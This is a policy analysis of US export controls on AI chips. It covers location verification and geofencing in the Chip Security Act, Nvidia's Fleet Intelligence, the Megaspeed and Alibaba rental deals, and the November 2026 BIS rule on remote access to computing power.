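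The department would have to explain how the rules apply in countries that restrict data transfers, which would partly address TechNet's objection about data sovereignty. It could also waive the requirements, but a waiver would be hard to obtain. The department would have to find that the requirements put an undue burden on American competitiveness, that the mechanisms conflicted with national security, and that its other powers had not dealt with competition from foreign chips the rules don't cover. It would then have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification.

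### The clause on kill switches and geofencing

Under the June amendment, the act does not "direct the Secretary" of Commerce to require any mechanism that may hinder a chip's capability or functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". It also does not direct the Secretary to require physical changes to a chip's hardware for location verification.

Read literally, this wording is weaker than a ban, because a law that does not direct the Secretary to require geofencing may still allow it. The amendment would have the department study ways to prevent "unauthorized use" of chips, then let it require any stronger mechanism it thought appropriate. An operating licence that expires when a chip leaves Malaysia would qualify. Chip makers would object that Congress named geofencing precisely to exclude it, and a court might well agree.

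BIS might be able to require geofencing without the act. The same list preserves the department's other enforcement powers, and the amendment would not stop BIS from making geofencing a condition of an individual export licence.

The clause may not have survived the negotiations word for word. Shepardson and Freifeld describe the December text's new tracking duties but do not mention kill switches or geofencing, so their account does not show whether the clause changed. Lawmakers did rewrite other parts of the package. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, told Shepardson and Freifeld that lawmakers had softened the MATCH Act, the bill's measure on chipmaking equipment.

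Deleting the clause would change less than the debate over it suggests. It would not create a geofence, because no part of the June amendment requires a chip to stop working. But it would remove the chip makers' best legal argument against a later geofence, and make it harder for Nvidia to reassure a buyer in Malaysia or Brazil that American law does not call for an off-switch.

### Sponsors and industry

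The sponsors mainly argue that the old methods of enforcement are no longer enough to stop smugglers. In a 2026 letter, the office of Senator Cotton, a sponsor of the Senate's version, pointed to the ways smugglers had hidden diversions in past cases and called for "more modern, creative solutions", while conceding that "no tool is foolproof".

The sponsors also hope for more trade. The 2025 bill's findings, reproduced by congress.wiki, anticipated "streamlined and larger shipments" to partner countries. Under the June terms, the department would only recommend looser controls for chips that carry the mechanisms. But *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office's estimate of the committee's version, forecasts that the act would lead BIS to deny more export licences. This evidence is weak because the office gives no number, but the office has no commercial interest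 in the outcome.

The same estimate puts the government's cost at $12 million through fiscal 2031, enough for ten extra BIS employees at $240,000 a year each. They would finish the regulations, process licence applications, look for unlicensed exporters and write the reports to Congress. Investigating chips that stop reporting their location could take several times as many people, so either companies would do most of that work or BIS would need a larger budget.

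The Congressional Budget Office also found that private costs would stay below $214 million a year, but that finding excludes the cost of the mechanisms themselves. Conditions on an export licence do not legally count as a mandate, because companies have no right to the licence. The office therefore counted only the cost to companies that need no licence but would have to answer the department's requests for information.

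The chip industry has opposed tracking mandates mostly on feasibility grounds, though it has also raised security objections. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association called the mandates "potentially infeasible." That was a fair criticism of pings, which nobody had run on exported chips at scale. It doesn't apply to audits, which BIS already carries out and which the bill's drafts had accepted since July 2025.

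Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia had privately said it could implement chip tracking, which suggests that the company was less doubtful than its trade association. The magazine published his account on 12 November 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026). Foster said that Nvidia's representatives "never put anything in writing". Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm the story, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

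A sponsor's memory of an unrecorded conversation would be weak evidence on its own, but Foster's is believable because it agrees with the public evidence, which includes the demonstration on H100s and Nvidia's own monitoring service. The Center for AI Safety also states that Nvidia agrees it can verify location in software. Foster's account and the association's position do not quite contradict each other, since the association speaks for many companies and a smaller chip maker may find it hard to build what Nvidia can. But if Foster is right, "potentially infeasible" never described Nvidia's own situation well.

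### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers with many GPUs monitor their chips' performance across several data centres, using readings such as power use and temperature, with location as a by-product. According to Newsroom America, Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the service could indicate which country chips were in, but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling.

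For the first year, customers could choose whether to use it. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would tighten its export safeguards, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. The measures include mandatory location verification through Fleet Intelligence for neoclouds (cloud companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States. The announcement came three days before Scott's approval, when a legal requirement already looked likely. Nvidia may have hoped to influence which kind of check the Commerce Department would accept.

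Applying the rule to neoclouds is sensible, since Megaspeed, for example, rents out chips. But the rule would miss any shell company that claimed to be in another business. Nvidia would also have to enforce it on customers who bought their servers from Dell, Super Micro or a reseller. Nvidia could presumably refuse them future chips or support, but while that would matter a great deal to a growing cloud company, it wouldn't matter to a front that expects to close within a year.

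Neither Fleet Intelligence nor a ping-based check can disable a chip. They differ in who controls them:

| | Fleet Intelligence as an option | Fleet Intelligence as a condition for non-US neoclouds | Independent ping-based check, as CSET proposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | The customer, with Nvidia's software | The neocloud, with Nvidia's software | A third party that BIS certifies |
| Who sees the result | The customer | Presumably Nvidia too | The third party, and BIS if something is wrong |
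| What an owner risks by refusing | Nothing | Probably future supplies from Nvidia | A breach of export rules, if BIS makes the check mandatory |

The company under suspicion runs Fleet Intelligence itself, and any H100s it owns would report without signed proof of their identity. Nvidia also earns money from the customers it would be checking. An honest compliance team can work under those conditions, as bank compliance teams do, but outsiders would have more reason to trust a check by someone who loses nothing when a large buyer fails it.

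The requirement makes it harder for Nvidia to plead ignorance if a Malaysian customer's chips turn up in China or a customer's whole fleet stops reporting. That may be the new policy's most useful effect, even if the location estimates are crude.

Fleet Intelligence could also be used to comply with the Chip Security Act. It might qualify as ping-based verification if Nvidia timed the signed replies from trusted landmarks, or the department could approve it as another reliable method. The testing period CSET suggests would be valuable because inspectors could compare the software's location reports with the chips they found on site.

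### Other chip makers

Alphabet, Google's parent company, already tracks the location of its in-house AI chips across all its data centres to protect them against theft and other security breaches, according to two sources cited in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. If so, tracking a large fleet is practical. But Alphabet runs those data centres itself and wants accurate location data, so its experience is little evidence that tracking would work on an owner who is trying to cheat.

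AMD and Intel do not appear to have announced a requirement like Nvidia's. The act would apply to their data-centre chips on the same terms as Nvidia's. Until it does, a neocloud that dislikes Nvidia's new requirement can try to buy from AMD instead.

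## How does renting chips remotely get around a limit on location?

A company in Shenzhen can train an AI model on chips located elsewhere through *remote access*, which means using them over a network, usually by renting them from a cloud provider. Suppose a cloud company in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, has imported 8,000 B200s under a valid export licence and installed them in the data centre named on the licence.

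1. The Chinese developer signs a contract for three months' use of the chips, perhaps through a subsidiary in Singapore, and receives login details.
2. Its engineers upload their training data and code from Shenzhen and start the run.
3. A landmark server in Singapore pings the chips every day. They answer quickly and with genuine signatures, so the verifier records them as present. If the chips need operating licences, the issuer renews them.
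4. At the end of the run, the engineers download the model's *weights*, the numbers that training has produced, and delete their files from the servers.
5. The developer runs the model in China, on far fewer chips than the training required.

The location check and the geofence have both worked correctly, because they depend on where the chips are, and the chips are in Johor. Adding landmarks or protecting the key better would not prevent the remote use. An issuer could refuse to renew the licences because of who was using the chips, but it would have to learn the user's identity from the provider, since a ping contains no information about the customer.

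Locating the customer instead of the chips would not help much. The provider could block logins from Chinese internet addresses, but the engineers could connect through a VPN, have a colleague in Singapore log in for them, or travel abroad themselves. In March 2025, Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data to train models on Nvidia chips there, and planned to take the models home, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Fortune (2025).

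### What the provider rents out

Cloud companies sell access to AI chips in several forms, and the form determines how much they can see:

| What the customer rents | What the customer controls | What the provider can normally see |
|---|---|---|
| Whole machines | Nearly all the software, the data and the model | Who pays, how many machines, for how long, and their power use and network traffic |
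| Managed training | The data and the settings of the run | All of that, plus the type and size of the job, and often the data |
| Answers from a finished model | Only the questions | The questions and answers, unless the provider has agreed not to keep them |

The Johor developer would want to rent whole machines so that it could use its own training software, keep its methods private and download the trained weights. A customer who buys only answers from a provider's model never receives that model's weights, and the provider can refuse a request or close the account.

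A provider that rents out whole machines can still learn a good deal about how they are used. For example, thousands of chips working at a steady load for weeks are probably training a large model. Jennifer Tang and Gabrielle Tran of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, point out that providers already meter use for billing and can in principle withdraw access in real time (Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*). They think this can make cloud access look easier to trace than exported chips. But metering records how much computing an account has used, and the provider may not know who the end user is, because the account may belong to an intermediary. If the customer switches on confidential computing, the provider sees even less of the work.

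A tenant who rents whole machines may also control the processor that relays the location checks. The provider would then need a contract term, or separate management hardware, to ensure that the chips keep responding to the checks.

### Why export law allowed it

Export controls traditionally apply when goods or technology cross a border or change hands. A server in Johor does neither when someone in Shenzhen logs in to it. In January 2009 BIS concluded in an advisory opinion that supplying computing power through a cloud was not subject to its export rules, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS similarly allowed American companies to let foreigners use programs on their servers, as long as those users could not download the programs or obtain their code, a licence key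 or controlled technology.

TechSpot reported that the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS did not enforce, would have made it a violation to lease restricted chips abroad to Chinese customers. The rule also created a control category for model weights, which Morrison Foerster lists among the parts that BIS formally removed in November 2026.

Some arrangements needed a licence anyway, including sales of advanced chips to a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary. In May 2025 BIS warned that suppliers might also need a licence if they knew a cloud provider would use the chips to train models for Chinese military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The H200 licences offered from January 2026 go further and, according to Tang and Tran, require disclosure of prospective remote users and forbid unauthorised remote access by third parties.

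On 19 November 2026 BIS extended its licence requirements to large-scale rental to Chinese companies, but the deals described below began before that. The legal position until then was roughly this:

| Arrangement | Legal position before 19 November 2026 | Would a location check detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese company rents chips from a non-Chinese owner in Malaysia | Generally lawful | No |
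| A Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary buys chips without a licence | Unlawful | No |
| A reseller sends chips from Malaysia to Shenzhen without a licence | Unlawful | Probably, from a slow reply or none |

Some deals are hard to classify. If a Chinese customer pays for the servers and uses all of them, the legal owner may do little more than look after them. Morrison Foerster say that, in the November rule, BIS made "significant but contestable assertions" about the legality of earlier data centres that served Chinese companies remotely. Some rentals that the parties thought lawful may therefore end up in court.

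### Megaspeed and Alibaba

Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company linked to the Super Micro case, shows how hard the three arrangements can be to tell apart. According to Crypto News Navigator's summary of a Bloomberg investigation, the US inquiry into the company centres on whether it moved chips to China without licences and whether it is Chinese in practice despite its Singapore registration. Neither question concerns its rental of chips to Chinese customers, which was generally lawful at the time.

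C4ADS put Megaspeed's imports of Nvidia hardware through 2025 at $4.6 billion and found a network of owners who may have ties to China. The company had seven subsidiaries in five foreign markets, according to *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (Cheong and Liang, 2026).

On 1 December 2026 Reuters reported on 110 of Megaspeed's internal contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, totalling $13.3 billion. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) lists the largest entries, but notes that the total includes deposits, loans, amendments and overlapping deals. The Reuters story, published by AsiaOne as *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026, headline in Singapore dollars), names Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology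 company Alibaba, as one of the largest customers. Under its agreements, Apex would use chips in overseas data centres instead of buying them.

The records count servers and "modules" instead of chips. The prices suggest that the H100 and H200 servers hold the usual eight chips each, and that the Blackwell modules are whole racks of 72. On that assumption, the main entries work out as follows:

| Entry in Megaspeed's records | Units | Chips implied | Listed value |
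|---|---|---|---|
| H100 servers bought | 3,450 | 27,600 | $843 million |
| H200 servers bought | 3,066 | 24,500 | $746 million |
| GB300 Blackwell racks bought | 249 | 17,900 | $804 million |
| Deposit from Apex, March 2025 | 615 | 44,300 | $2.12 billion |
| Deposit from Apex, March 2025 | 440 | 31,700 | $1.52 billion |

(The two deposits may partly cover the same racks.)

Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, bought much of this hardware from Aivres, a California server maker. Aivres has ownership ties to Inspur, a Chinese company that the US government blacklisted in 2023. According to Tom's Hardware's summary of a New York Times report, Aivres could lawfully buy and resell Nvidia products because it operates as an American company.

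Some purchases appear to match what Alibaba was renting. A supplementary agreement among the Apex deals adds 44,820 petaflops of computing power for $1.1 billion. A 72-chip Blackwell rack supplies about 180 petaflops at 16-bit precision. At that rate, 249 racks supply 44,820 petaflops, so the agreement very probably covers the 249 racks that Speedmatrix ordered in July 2025. Another Apex agreement covers 2,248 modules, the same as the number of H200 servers in one of the purchase orders. Reuters did not draw either connection, and could not establish which deals went ahead or who ended up using the machines.

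The deposits also make the deal look less like a rental. Apex's refundable deposits come to about $3.4 million per rack, slightly more than the $3.2 million Speedmatrix paid for each GB300 rack. A customer who deposits the price of the hardware in advance takes on much of a buyer's financial risk, even if another company bought it. This helps explain why Washington was suspicious of the deal, though it does not prove the deal was unlawful.

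The records do not show any hardware reaching China. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing and says it complies with US export controls. Alibaba says Apex never diverted chips in violation of US restrictions. The US government nevertheless blacklisted Megaspeed and Apex on 23 November over the risk of diversion.

A working location check on all of Megaspeed's chips could have helped determine whether the GPUs that Nvidia did not find at the company's sites had left the country, but it could not have shown who controlled Megaspeed or that Alibaba was a customer.

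In November Bloomberg (2026) reported that two Chinese companies had installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang, Megaspeed's founder. If the chips got there without a licence, this was ordinary diversion, which a location check could have detected.

### Other tenants

Megaspeed is the best-documented of many providers. TechSpot reported in 2025 that Alibaba and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, were moving AI training offshore, and that leasing from foreign-owned data centres had become a central way for Chinese companies to use Nvidia's best chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* treats a cluster in Johor that ByteDance uses with the American cloud company Oracle as the biggest variable in its estimate of Chinese computing abroad. It also mentions ByteDance's work with Aolani Cloud and a facility used by the Chinese company INF Tech.

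Malaysia is the most common location, but Megaspeed's records also describe a project for Apex in Indonesia with 625 systems, worth about $340 million. They also list 85 racks of Blackwell chips, or about 6,100 chips at 72 per rack, due at a data centre in Bangkok in April 2025. BIS now restricts exports to all three countries because of diversion, but a Chinese tenant can use chips there without diverting any.

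### How much computing do Chinese companies use abroad?

The best available estimate is ChinaTalk's, which added up known clusters, projects and tenders and then multiplied the result to allow for deals nobody has discovered. It came to about a million H100-equivalents, more than any single source of chips inside China:

| Computing power available to Chinese companies | H100-equivalents (median) | Range |
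|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally, in China | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips, in China | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chips from Chinese makers, in China | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips used remotely, abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |

By these median estimates, Chinese companies have the use of 2.8 million H100-equivalents of computing power, about 36% of it through remote access to chips abroad. Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's computing power alone at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents.

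The figure for remote access is the least reliable of the four. ChinaTalk's author calls it "the mother of all uncertainties", and the multiplier for undiscovered deals is a guess. A separate estimate in ChinaTalk, based on how much computing Chinese models seem to need, also came to 2.8 million. The two writers did not share their numbers beforehand, so the match gives mild support to the total, though not to the split between home and abroad. The second writer also admits to a good deal of guesswork.

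*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives much wider bounds, from 670,000 to about 9 million. The upper bound is about five times everything ChinaTalk counts inside China, so it is better read as the most that cloud companies could supply than as a plausible estimate. The lower bound is close to the bottom of ChinaTalk's range.

How much computing power China has at home is also uncertain. Epoch AI estimated that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Out of a world total of about 20 million H100-equivalents, that would be roughly a million, and renting would double it. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis says that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. If an H100 needs about 1.4 kW with its share of cooling and other equipment, that is enough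 power for about a million H100s. On SemiAnalysis's figure, remote access would be a smaller share of China's total, though still a large one.

The value of a geofence hardly depends on which of these is right. Even ChinaTalk's low figure of 600,000 exceeds its median estimate for smuggling, so a perfect geofence on every smuggled chip would probably have left Chinese companies with more computing power from restricted chips than it took away.

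### Does distance matter?

Training data has to reach Malaysia and the model has to come back. The time this takes in seconds is the number of bytes, multiplied by eight to give bits, divided by the speed of the link in bits per second. A large text collection might take up 60 terabytes. Over a 10-gigabit link, which a company can lease,

60 × 10¹² × 8 ÷ 10¹⁰ = 48,000 seconds, or about 13 hours.

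Transferring a finished 1-terabyte model takes about 13 minutes. If congestion halved the speed, the data would take 27 hours and the model 27 minutes. Both times are short compared with a training run that lasts for weeks. Video files are larger, and sending 5 petabytes of video would take 46 days even at full speed, so flying with hard drives can make sense.

Latency, the delay before a signal arrives, does not stop Chinese companies from training large models on a single foreign cluster. The heavy traffic in a training run passes between the chips, which are a few metres apart in Johor. The engineers in Shenzhen only send instructions and read progress reports, and a delay of 26 ms or even a full second in these does not affect the run. ChinaTalk nevertheless cites latency as a reason to doubt that Chinese companies can use their foreign computing for large-scale training. A reader commenting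 on the article disagreed for much the same reason, and suggested that Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad were a likelier obstacle.

Distance does matter if the developer tries to join separate clusters into one. In the earlier Blackwell example, sending the 82 GB of updates from Johor to Shenzhen over the 10-gigabit link would take 66 seconds, nearly five times as long as the 14-second training step that produced them. ChinaTalk's million H100-equivalents are spread over many sites, so a developer could not easily use them all for a single run, but could still do several large runs at different sites.

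Serving users is different because someone is waiting for each answer. A 26 ms round trip between Shenzhen and Johor is too short to notice in a chat, but the link may be much slower in practice, as the average of 356 ms between Seoul and Shanghai shows. Delays also add up when a program has to send the model many requests in sequence. A hundred requests would add 2.6 seconds at 26 ms each, or about 36 seconds at 356 ms each. Delays would affect voice assistants and robots more than chatbots.

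Chinese companies can benefit from using chips abroad when their customers are outside China. Caixin's *Chinese Companies Need a New Cloud Playbook for AI Abroad* (2026) describes pressure on cloud providers to supply Chinese companies with computing power, technical staff and compliance help in foreign markets. A company selling an AI service in Jakarta has good reason to run it in Southeast Asia, regardless of US rules.

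### What a tenant does not get

A company that rents chips remotely may lose access to them when US policy changes, while a company with smuggled chips in Shenzhen can keep using them. SemiAnalysis estimates that $12.58 billion of AI cloud business has been delayed or cancelled since the November rule, and existing large rentals need a licence by 17 February 2027 to continue.

Landlords can act even faster than regulators. Many cloud companies rent space in other companies' buildings, so a customer in Shenzhen may depend on both a cloud company and its landlord abroad. In April 2026 Bridge Data Centres, which belongs to the American investment firm Bain Capital, removed Megaspeed from its Malaysian site and gave the space to another cloud provider, Zenlayer, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Bain Capital’s data centre unit cuts ties with Nvidia buyer* (2026). After the November blacklisting,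 the data-centre operator DayOne told lenders that it was ending its contract with Speedmatrix, which leased 18 megawatts from it (Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026)). Eighteen megawatts is enough to power roughly 13,000 H100s.

Eviction stops the work, but the owner keeps the chips and has to find somewhere else to put them. This is one point in the rental business when a location check would be very useful, because the owner has lost its customers and is suddenly moving thousands of servers.

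The threat of being cut off constrains training less than it might seem, because the tenant can send checkpoints home during the run. A checkpoint with everything needed to resume training can be several times the size of the finished model, but even 8 terabytes would cross the 10-gigabit link in under two hours. If the provider closed the account a month into the run, the tenant would lose a few hours' work and need other chips to finish, but it could keep every model it had already downloaded.

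Renting also leaves records with third parties. Smugglers keep records too, as indictments show, but a cloud provider routinely keeps contracts, invoices and usage logs, which a court or regulator can demand. Reuters reconstructed much of Megaspeed's business from one set of internal approvals.

This is a serious drawback for secret military work. A Chinese weapons laboratory would be unwise to put classified data on a machine whose owner might comply with a US subpoena. Confidential computing would hide the data from casual inspection, but the laboratory would have to rely on an American company's keys, and strangers would have physical access to the hardware. However, a commercial developer could train a general model in Malaysia on public data and send it home. The laboratory could then adapt the model in China using its secret data, and adapting it takes far less computing power than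 training it. The military could therefore benefit from foreign clouds even if it were barred from using them.

Governments on both sides can interrupt a rental. Beijing can restrict what data its companies send abroad, and it has threatened countermeasures against the US rule, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). The host country can also act, and Malaysia's government said it was verifying the reports about the engineers with the hard drives.

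Cost can favor either renting or buying. Tang and Tran note that owning hardware can be cheaper and more predictable than renting it. If the $1.1 billion agreement does cover the 249 racks, Alibaba's unit agreed to pay about 17% more than the $940 million that Speedmatrix spent on the racks and their extra components, without owning them at the end. But a Chinese company cannot legally buy such racks, and smuggled ones usually carry a mark-up. Rented clusters also come with maintenance, whereas ChinaTalk says Nvidia would not service a large cluster of smuggled racks if something broke.

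For training a commercial model, renting chips works almost as well as owning them for as long as access lasts, and in some respects better than smuggling them. Renting works less well for serving users inside China, and poorly for classified work or for a government that wants computing power no foreigner can switch off.

In 2024 and 2025 Chinese companies could lawfully rent Nvidia's best chips in data centres a few hours' flight away, yet smugglers still sold what were probably hundreds of thousands of chips in China. Some of the buyers may have been too small, or too closely tied to the military, for a foreign provider to accept. Others presumably wanted chips that nobody could take away. Tang and Tran expect the two channels to affect each other, so more buyers may turn to smuggling if cloud access tightens. A geofence alone would instead push buyers towards renting chips in data centres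 abroad, such as those in Johor.

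## Could remote access be restricted too?

Since 19 November 2026, BIS has required US approval for large rentals of computing power to Chinese companies if the data centre is abroad. In the nearly three years before that, Washington proposed several ways to control remote access but enforced very little. Rogelberg (2026) points out in *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips* that the rule does not cover data centres on American soil.

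### From customer checks to a licence

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify the identities of their foreign customers, collect their names, addresses, payment sources and IP addresses, and make their foreign resellers do the same. Providers would also have had to tell the department when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The department took comments until April 2024 but had not issued a final rule by January 2025, when President Trump revoked one of the two executive orders behind the proposal. The proposal covered only American providers and their resellers, so it would not have applied to a Malaysian company with its own Nvidia chips.

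BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* addressed chip rental by controlling the models that customers trained. It covered the weights of the most advanced models whose developers keep them private, generally those trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. BIS warned cloud providers that if they helped a company from outside a short list of countries train such a model, there was a "substantial risk" that the weights would be exported illegally, and the provider might then have aided the violation. Some chip buyers would also have had to promise not to transfer chips outside a group of 18 places, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan. According to a legal summary on JD Supra, renting the chips out over a network counted as a transfer. BIS wanted the promise before export for shipments above the equivalent of about 16,000 H100s. It dropped the rule in May 2025, days before companies had to comply with most of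 it.

The guidance BIS issued in its place covered rentals only when they were used for training AI for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction, so a provider in Johor could keep renting chips to an ordinary commercial developer from Shenzhen.

The Remote Access Security Act would change the underlying law to let the Commerce Department control a foreigner's use of a restricted item over a network, wherever the item is. The department would not have to use this power. The House passed one version in September 2024 and another in January 2026, but neither has become law.

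Also in January 2026, BIS set conditions on remote users of the H200s it was prepared to license for China. The rule, published in the Federal Register, requires the final recipient to run "rigorous" know-your-customer checks on who its customers are and who owns them, to prevent unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. Exporters must also list the intended remote users who are in, or have a parent company in, any of eight countries including China, Russia and Iran, according to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*. So for ten months, the rules on remote users were stricter, at least on paper, for a lawfully exported H200 in Shanghai than for an H200 in Johor.

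The guidance of 31 May 2026 concerned Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, which need a licence to obtain chips wherever they are based. It did not stop them from renting chips owned by others. It also let data centres that had received chips without the required licence keep using and servicing them until further notice, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells.

### How the November 2026 rule works

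The BIS rule requires a licence to supply chips to a data centre that will give Chinese companies a "significant" amount of computing power. BIS did not declare that logging in to a foreign server is an export. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* notes that the rule narrows the bureau's old position on cloud computing without entirely overturning it.

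"Significant" means more than 12 million units of *total processing performance* (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800, and a B200's is about 36,000. The threshold is therefore roughly 760 H100s or 330 B200s. The 8,000 B200s in the Johor example have about 24 times that much TPP.

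Morrison Foerster explain that the limit applies to a single data centre or to several "linked" ones that share resources and balance work as a unified whole. It is less clear whether it applies to each Chinese customer separately or to all of them combined, because the Bureau of Industry and Security refers to computing power for "companies" in the rule's summary and for "an entity" in its background section. A site with ten small Chinese tenants might need a licence if their computing power is combined, but not if it is counted separately.

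The rule also covers chips that are already abroad. If a data centre in Johor starts with Malaysian customers and later rents capacity above the threshold to a company from Shenzhen, its owner or operator needs a licence for the change. Servers that contain American chips are covered even if most of their parts are foreign. BIS will review licence applications case by case rather than ban such rentals outright. It is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and could still revise the rule.

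"Commercial recommender systems", which choose the videos or products that an app shows its users, need no licence because BIS considers them less of a threat to national security. This exemption may be the rule's weakest point, because the same chips can run a recommender system and train a language model. ByteDance, for example, does both. A provider that rents out whole machines would struggle to tell which a customer was doing, and the customer could switch between them after an inspection.

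### What the defence bill would add

A remote-access licence may soon have a basis in statute as well. Chris McGuire, the former White House official, told Shepardson and Freifeld that the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) would make the Commerce Department require a licence for remote access to AI chips. It was still a bill on 9 December 2026. This brief description leaves out who would have to apply, which chips and users the requirement would cover, and how soon the department would have to act.

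If the department could comply by keeping the November rule, the same suppliers and data-centre operators would need licences for the same customers. The main change would be that a later administration could not drop the requirement on its own, the way this one dropped the AI Diffusion Rule. If the bill instead requires a licence for the access itself, an American provider might need one to serve a Chinese customer from Texas. That would be a much bigger change, and the Remote Access Security Act would have made that kind of control possible.

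### What each check would reveal

Enforcing any restriction on remote access would require finding out who is using the chips. Four kinds of check could help, but a determined customer could get around them by hiding behind a shell company, renting from a reseller, or dividing the work among providers.

| Check | Shell company | Reseller | Several providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's identity | Finds the shell, not its owner | Finds only the reseller | Each provider knows only its own customer |
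| Ownership | Works if the records are honest | Fails if the user has no stake in the reseller | Can connect accounts with one owner, if someone compares them |
| Amount of computing | Shows use out of proportion to the shell's business | Shows the total resold, not who got it | Fails unless auditors pool their figures |
| Large training runs | Shows the run under the shell's name | Depends on the reseller's cooperation | Fails if each part is below the limit |

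In a know-your-customer check, the provider collects a new customer's registration papers and payment details, verifies them, compares the names with US blacklists, and asks what the computing is for. It should repeat the check if the account suddenly grows. Banks do much the same. The check stops blacklisted customers who use their own names, but a newly registered Singapore company can pass with genuine documents.

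*Ownership tracing* tries to find out who owns or controls that company. The provider looks up its shareholders, then their shareholders, until it reaches people or a parent company. This would have worked on Apex, the Singapore subsidiary that rented from Megaspeed, because Alibaba's ownership of it was not hidden. It works much less well if a nominee holds the shares or if a customer has influence without ownership. For example, a customer that appears to be an ordinary tenant could gain control of a data centre by paying a large deposit, without owning any of it.

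Rules based on a fixed ownership share are easy to apply but also easy to avoid. In September 2025 BIS extended its blacklist restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed firms, then suspended the change until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025). Unless BIS has extended the suspension, the change is back in force. Even then, a 49% stake would be too small to trigger the restrictions. The November rule handles this better because data centres and exporters must check for indirect control as well as ownership.

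A computing audit starts with the machines instead of the customer. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 H100s, which provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If customers' bills account for 5.2 million hours, and repairs and idle time for another million, then a million hours are missing. That equals the output of about 1,400 chips running all month, nearly twice the November threshold. The auditor would not know who had used the missing hours, but the operator would have to explain the gap.

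Auditors could catch resale only by checking the resellers' records as well as the operator's. If a cloud company in Jakarta rents 2,000 chips from an operator in Johor and rents them out again, auditors will find no discrepancy in the Johor operator's books. The operator would have to require the Jakarta company, by contract, to identify its own customers and open its records too. Each additional reseller makes the chips' users harder to trace, just as each extra sale makes a physical chip harder to trace.

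*Training-run reports* would focus on the largest jobs. A provider can estimate a run's size without seeing the customer's data by multiplying the number of chips, their full speed, the share of that speed they achieve and the running time. At 40% of full speed, 8,000 B200s would perform about 6 × 10²⁵ 16-bit operations in 90 days, below the 10²⁶ threshold at which the AI Diffusion Rule generally controlled a model's weights. The chips can do twice as many 8-bit operations in the same time, which would put the run above the threshold. A regulator would need to specify how to count operations in different number formats, and the provider may not know which format the customer is using.

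The Johor developer could split its training run between sites, but to stay below the November threshold at each site, it would have to spread its 8,000 chips over at least 25 unconnected data centres. Exchanging updates among them would slow training badly. If the developer linked the sites closely enough to prevent this slowdown, they might count as one data centre.

Splitting the run in time is much less burdensome. The developer could train in Johor for 45 days, send a checkpoint to a provider in another country, and continue there. Neither provider would see more than half the operations, and the move might delay the run by only a few hours. A limit on the number of chips would still apply to each half, but the customer could avoid it by renting fewer chips for longer. The November threshold falls between 700 and 800 H100s regardless of the rental period, so a customer could keep 700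 for years without exceeding it. Regulators should therefore watch both the number of chips and the total operations, and compare reports from different providers.

That comparison requires an agency to receive the reports. Providers can't make it on their own, and many would not want to reveal their customers to competitors.

### Which providers US law can reach

Washington's power over a rental depends on the nationality of the provider, the location of the data centre and the origin of the chips:

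| Provider and chips | Main source of US power | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| American provider in the United States | Direct authority over the company | Renting is not an export, so the November rule does not apply |
| American provider in Malaysia | Authority over both the company and the chips | Local law may restrict access to records |
| Malaysian provider with Nvidia chips | Export rules that follow the chips, and control of future supply | Inspections need local cooperation |
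| Malaysian provider with Huawei chips | A claim that Huawei used American technology | Washington cannot cut off the supply |

An American cloud company is the easiest to regulate, even abroad, because it has offices and money in the United States and officials can demand its records. Its exemption from the new licence requirement for Malaysia and the other four countries covers only sending chips there, so the separate rule on data centres still applies if it supplies too much computing power to a Chinese customer.

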